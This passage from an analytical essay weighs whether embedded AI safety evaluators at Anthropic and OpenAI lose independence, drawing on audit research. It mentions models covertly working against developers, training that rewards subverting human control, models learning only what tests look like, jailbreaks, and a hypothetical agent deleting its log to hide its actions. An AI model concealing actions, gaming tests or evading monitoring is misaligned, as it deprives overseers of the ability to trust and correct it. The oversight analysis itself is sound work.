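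Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A finding that Claude is unsafe could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell projects built on it. Accenture's conflict therefore goes beyond that of an auditor who sells consulting to a client, because it has a commercial interest in the reputation of the product it is evaluating. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations, which is plausible. Bell and colleagues' mixed results on audit clients that bought other services suggest that the effect of such ties depends on who else is scrutinizing the auditor's work.

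### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations for the first phase of its own program. Depending on the task, they can use unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. The tasks below come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi newsletter, 2026).

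| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then test its monitoring |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

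Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring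 system was off for a week, Apollo could report this only after finding the gap in the logs or getting OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

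These limits would reduce some kinds of closeness, since people who rarely talk seldom become friends. But they let the company choose whom the evaluators get to know. They also make it hard for a worried employee to approach an evaluator without OpenAI finding out, and some employees may already be nervous after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The limits therefore probably hurt the evaluators' ability to notice problems more than they help them stay detached.

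Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the organizations are credible, but he says it falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work for OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might make another offer.

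### What an outsider cannot see

Apollo Research argues that testing only finished models misses problems that arise during training. At OpenAI, it will check the claim, among others, that training did not reward models for subverting human control. This requires the training data and records of what developers changed during training. A finished model that behaves well in tests may have learned good behavior or just what the tests look like. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), notes that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has just trained its models to do well on its alignment tests.

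Outside testers can also be unable to check the final version of a model before release. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's protections. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The institute's distance from OpenAI protected it from familiarity but left it unable to determine whether the final safeguards worked.

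METR's work at Anthropic shows what evaluators gain from greater access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. They examined internal data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this project began before the embedded program and is separate from it, but the access was similar enough for the results to be informative.

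METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9.

With a range that wide, a sympathetic evaluator could choose a figure that favors the company without breaking any rule of method. But it's not obvious which figure Anthropic would prefer. An estimate of fast progress might attract investors before a stock-market listing, but it might also embarrass a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. Researchers looking for softening in such an estimate would first have to decide which direction counts as lenient.

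METR's verdict on Anthropic's August risk report is easier to interpret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models available in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please its hosts could easily have justified leaving that out.

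The review can look gentler than METR's verdict in May that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR criticized, among other things, the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. However, the two reviews cover different reports and different models, and Anthropic shared extensive private data for the later review. The milder tone could come from a better report, better evidence or growing sympathy. To separate these explanations, someone with no ties to Anthropic would have to judge the same private evidence.

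### Evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about the pace of development but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

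McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks METR worries about. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement could mean that both parties were careful and read the evidence correctly, or that they share an outlook and so read it the same way.

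This is a reasonable defense of each removal, but together the removals take away the main protection against an evaluator whose judgment has softened. Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, readers of a redacted report can't repeat the measurements, so they must trust METR's judgment, which familiarity could affect. Cotra makes a related argument about the whole field. She writes that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. She would like the evidence to be public.

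Accountants' safeguards include review by a colleague outside the team. This is also harder here, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR colleagues outside the team from warning it if it starts to excuse too much.

### The ties that evaluators disclose

METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for assessing the company's pace. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use of their models, and METR used them mostly to analyze data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluation.

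Free tokens are a small benefit compared with an audit fee, and taking them from several competitors reduces METR's dependence on any one company. Access is harder to do without, because METR examines the most advanced models and needs the companies that own them to keep letting it in. It may therefore depend on them operationally even while it refuses their money. It also has a reason to be strict, since its donors and readers have little use for an evaluator they believe has become lenient.

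METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research center with some of them. The bar on shares does not address these ties. Under the accountants' definition, they would matter from the team's first day. They may also help, because someone who knows the people involved can find out faster whom to ask and may hear about worries that a stranger never would.

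METR says it is committed to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments, but disclosure did little to reduce favoritism in the Munich gift experiment. To learn whether a friendship had changed a verdict, readers would need to compare how evaluators with and without friends at the company judged the same material.

### Who controls the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Evelyn Aswad also asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The public promises of editorial freedom came before the companies had agreed to it in private. Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, and that Anthropic's position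 had softened by October 8. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Two of the ideas under discussion to prevent leaks would change how close evaluators become to a company. Under one, employees would watch the embedded team at work, which could discourage their colleagues from speaking frankly to the evaluators. Under the other, evaluators would work at only one AI company at a time, which would make them more dependent on their host and less able to compare companies. An evaluator who sees two companies in the same month may notice that one treats a problem as normal when the other would treat it as an emergency.

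The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Of these requests, OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo meets the one for private interviews least well.

The companies' stake in the evaluators' verdicts is likely to grow. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its AI, so a report on misaligned behavior could become relevant in court. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending this aim and saying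 that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz finds the draft unacceptable for other reasons, including its limits on state law. If such a law passed, a mild verdict would be far more valuable to a company than it is now, and the standards for who may evaluate would matter more as a result.

### Years of contact

The two companies' terms deal with money and publication much more fully than with time.

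| Concern | Terms that address it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Anthropic's evaluators should hold no shares; METR took no payment for its assessment | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses free tokens |
| Publication | METR and Apollo can publish unfavorable findings and describe redactions | The companies can remove confidential evidence; new evaluators at Anthropic need approval |
| Years of contact | Apollo's first assignment lasts four months | The published accounts mention no limit on total years or change of staff |

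Apollo's four-month placement is the length of a project, but OpenAI plans further embedded work, so the same people could return. METR was working with the companies before the new programs began. Its list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes one done in partnership with OpenAI in April 2025 and three more before the November 2026 agreement. By the time OpenAI announced its four assessors, METR had worked with the company for at least 19 months.

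These evaluators have been in place for well under the five years after which an American audit partner must leave a client. A strict time limit now would remove them just as they were learning their way around, and it would do nothing about friendships that began before the posting. But none of the arrangements, including those at Anthropic and OpenAI, sets a date after which someone new must evaluate the company.

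## Which findings carry over to embedded AI safety staff

An accounting regulator would worry about evaluators who can stay at an AI company indefinitely. But AI companies differ from audit clients in other ways, and some of those differences make softening less likely. For eight conditions, the table shows whether softening is more or less likely than in an ordinary audit of a listed company.

| Condition | Audit of a listed company | Internal safety staff | Embedded evaluators |
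|---|---|---|---|
| Years of contact | Lead partner stays up to five or seven years | Less: most Anthropic employees joined within two years | Less: placements so far last weeks or months |
| Presence | A few hundred hours a year for a lead partner | More: there every day | More: there every day during a placement |
| Who pays | The client | More: salary and shares | Less for METR and Transluce, which take no fee; not for Accenture |
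| Rules and liability | Binding code, inspections, lawsuits | More: no binding professional code | More: voluntary standards |
| Whether errors come to light | Sometimes, as restatements or bankruptcies | More: many errors may never show | More: redactions also hide evidence |
| Room for judgment | Detailed accounting rules | More: few agreed thresholds | More: few agreed thresholds |
| Check by a successor | On a known date | Less where outsiders read their work, otherwise more | More: no end date, and few people see the evidence |
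| Selection | The client's directors choose the firm | More: people apply who share the company's aims | Slightly more: the company may also approve individuals |

Counting the entries would be misleading, because some conditions have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Fees and future access

Some embedded evaluators have an advantage over auditors because they take no fee. METR pays for its own work and accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers computing costs and lends equipment and workspace but pays nothing else. At supplier factories, who paid the auditor made about twice as much difference as whether the auditor had been there before, so evaluators who take no fee avoid the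 larger of those two influences.

This arrangement may be hard to extend to every company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators still need a viable business model. Anthropic funds Accenture directly. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that organizations with embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with leading AI companies. Accenture, which sells projects built on Claude, would not meet that condition.

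Evaluators who take no money can still lose access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits for leading AI companies. They argue that a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict is not enough, because auditors may still believe that favorable findings will bring future work or continued access. Transluce is in roughly this position with OpenAI. Its first placement lasts six weeks from early December, and the two intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Nothing suggests that Transluce will go easy on OpenAI, but unlike a bank examiner, it has no legal right to return regardless of what its last report concluded. An evaluator that works with several companies, as METR does, can more easily risk offending one of them.

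### Rules borrowed from accountants

Brundage and colleagues take many of their independence rules from financial auditing. They want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue, and they want a cooling-off period for people who move between an auditor and an AI company. They consider internal audit departments too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own, and the same reasoning would apply to internal safety staff.

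Few people are qualified to audit AI companies, and many of them own shares in one. Former employees can't easily sell their shares if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from holding shares directly but let other team members disclose theirs instead. Accounting's limits on revenue from a single client are also hard to copy. Accountants often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but an AI audit firm with four equal clients would get 25% from each.

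Cooling-off periods and disclosure are supposed to reduce familiarity as well as self-interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't list a limit on years of service among such safeguards, and a limit would be hard to enforce with so few qualified people. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so evaluators helped draft rules that would apply to them.

A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, already requires them to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about friends and colleagues. He gives a hypothetical case that it might allow, in which an evaluator's sister offers him a job at the company he is evaluating, at four times his salary,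 and he then writes a favorable report. Of these gaps, the one for job offers has the best evidence behind it, because credit analysts who went to work for companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before they moved.

The reassuring, flat results for American audit partners come from a setting with inspections, lawsuits and compulsory rotation. The results were less reassuring for private clients and for Chinese provinces with weak legal institutions. Outside AI evaluators have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). We should therefore expect AI evaluation to resemble the weakly supervised settings more than American public audits, at least until someone creates an oversight body. Brundage and colleagues suggest one that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their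 credentials.

### Who chooses the reviewers and who checks them

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works inside the company, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes this kind of control over the research teams. Some screening is sensible, and a check for conflicts could protect independence, but a company could also use screening to turn away a known critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines, and a similar record of rejected staff would help readers judge the screening.

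Selection can make a group of reviewers lenient before any closeness develops. Limiting how long reviewers serve would not fix this, since each replacement would pass through the same screening. Internal staff are probably more exposed because they choose the company as well as being chosen by it.

If outside evaluators read internal staff's assessments, the staff are in a similar position to the loan officers in Argentina, who reported bad news before a successor could find it. Anthropic has had METR review several of its risk reports. The prospect of a critical review should discourage staff from excusing too much, provided METR can see the underlying evidence.

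Evaluators have no comparable check. Brundage and colleagues want audit records detailed enough for another auditor to reproduce the work, but redactions prevent this unless the second auditor has the same access. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could notice a conclusion too mild for the evidence, but it is part of the organization under review.

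### Months, hours and visits

The audit studies mostly found the weakest work in the first two or three years, when the auditor knew least. Placements of six weeks or four months end well inside that period. Selection effects explain part of the early weakness in auditing, but ignorance is clearly a problem in AI evaluation. According to Mother Jones, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In such a review, missing a problem is a more immediate danger than becoming too close to OpenAI's staff.

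However, people could become close faster than calendar time suggests. The median lead partner in the American data spent 293 hours a year on a client. An evaluator who works 40 hours a week inside an AI company would pass that figure in the eighth week and a partner's five-year total, 1,465 hours, in less than nine months. If softening depends on hours spent together, a year inside an AI company could be comparable to a partner's full term.

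Repeated visits may also matter, as they seemed to at medical device plants. METR lists three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments from before its team moved into the company, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research with OpenAI. But different employees may have done that earlier work.

Some ties may predate any professional contact. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR, because those rules would treat someone who had dated or lived with the people under audit as having a conflict of interest. METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties doesn't name anyone, so we don't know whether the argument applies to the six people at Anthropic.

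AI also changes so quickly that a reviewer's knowledge goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. An auditor's knowledge of a factory's stock may stay useful for a decade, while an evaluator may have to relearn much of the system after each major release. Friendships last longer than that, so a long posting could keep all the risk of closeness while losing some of the benefit of experience.

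### Odd behavior with several explanations

The most important difference between auditing and AI evaluation is probably that AI evaluation has vaguer standards, which leave more room for bias because people can interpret the same facts in several ways. An auditor who doubts the value of old stock can consult accounting rules, sales records and a rough agreement on how large an error must be to matter. Brundage and colleagues find no sufficiently detailed, accepted criteria for AI audits, and no agreement on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

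Suppose an AI agent finishes a test and then deletes the log of what it did. It may have been tidying up or hiding something, or its training may have rewarded it for leaving few files behind. An engineer who built the training program sincerely explains that these agents often tidy up. A reviewer who trusts the engineer can call the behavior harmless without ignoring any evidence. Another reviewer could call it a serious sign of deception, and they can't use the deleted log to settle the disagreement.

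Research on other reviewers supports the idea that closeness has the most influence when a case leaves room for judgment. This idea fits Bauer's results for an ambiguous case, the contrast between the recommendations and profit forecasts of underwriters' analysts, and the small difference that returning auditors made when they worked from a yes-or-no list.

METR encountered the same difficulty at Anthropic. It wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both sides were uncertain how to weigh it. A model may also behave differently outside tests, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much in other settings. A sympathetic reviewer therefore has a defensible reason to discount a troubling result.

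Vague standards strengthen whatever bias a reviewer already has, whether toward leniency or alarm. Someone who expects AI systems to deceive people may see concealment in an agent that was only tidying up, and an evaluator whose reputation rests on finding dangers has a reason to look for them. Daily contact with the company's staff would tend to make evaluators more lenient, but they don't all start with the same bias.

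Setting criteria before seeing the results would leave less room for either bias. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their questions, measures and standards for success in advance. For example, an evaluator could decide that any unexplained deletion of a log counts as serious. But criteria set in advance cover only behavior that someone anticipated, and embedded evaluators are useful in large part because they can find problems nobody expected.

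Vague standards also make mistakes harder to discover later. A recall shows that something was wrong with a medical device, but a verdict that a model's risk is low is a statement of probability, so a year without incidents doesn't prove it right. The company may also have replaced the model by then. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack do come to light, but mistakes about models that only the company uses may not. Transluce will have access to at least one such model at OpenAI but can't publish results about it. Apollo Research considers internal use one of the places where the most severe risks of losing control could arise (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026).

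### How much softening would cancel the gain

Whether softening outweighs the benefit of access depends on how much more an embedded reviewer notices. All the figures in this example are invented. They use the earlier breakdown into noticing a problem, judging it serious and reporting it. An outside tester, who sees only the finished model, catches

0.30 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.26, or about 26% of serious problems.

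An embedded reviewer notices 70% of serious problems and reports 90% of those they judge serious. If *s* is the chance that this reviewer judges a noticed problem serious, they catch

0.70 × *s* × 0.90 = 0.63*s*.

The two reviewers catch the same number of serious problems when *s* is 0.2565 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.41. The embedded reviewer could therefore excuse up to 59% of the serious problems they notice and still catch more than the tester.

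Few of the measured effects are that large. If an embedded reviewer softened by 4%, as the returning supplier auditors did, a starting figure of 0.90 would fall to about 0.86. The drop was larger in the Munich gift experiment, where decision makers' choice of a clearly better product fell from over 90% to about half, but that is still above 0.41. Ambiguous evidence and years of contact might produce larger effects, but nobody has measured them in AI evaluation.

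The result depends mainly on how much more one reviewer notices than the other. The next table keeps the embedded reviewer's figures the same and changes only how much the outside tester notices.

| Outside tester notices | Outside tester catches | Embedded reviewer does better if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 0.41 |
| 40% | 34% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 43% | 0.68 |
| 60% | 51% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.95 |

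Apollo Research gives a reason to expect a wide gap, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound. A new embedded reviewer might still take months to reach 70%.

Redactions can also cancel the gain, even if the reviewer's judgment doesn't soften. If a company's removals cut the chance that the public learns of a serious problem from 90% to 50%, the embedded reviewer would need an *s* above 0.73 to keep the public as well informed as the outside tester does. The company's board might still learn of the problem, so whether there is a gain depends on whom the evaluation is meant to inform.

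### Problems that an outsider would also notice

The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which both reviewers notice 70% of the problems. Access then gives the embedded reviewer no advantage, and any softening only reduces the number of problems they catch. If they judge only 60% of the problems serious, they catch 38 in a hundred, while the outside tester catches 60. This could happen with a released chatbot that gives dangerous instructions, because anyone with an account can test it.

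Most companies will have both hidden and visible problems. With *s* at 0.60, the embedded reviewer catches 12 more of every 100 hidden problems than the outside tester, but 22 fewer of every 100 visible ones. A company that had to choose one of them would do better with the embedded reviewer only if nearly two-thirds or more of its serious problems were hidden. A company that uses both could leave the visible problems to testers who have never worked in its offices.
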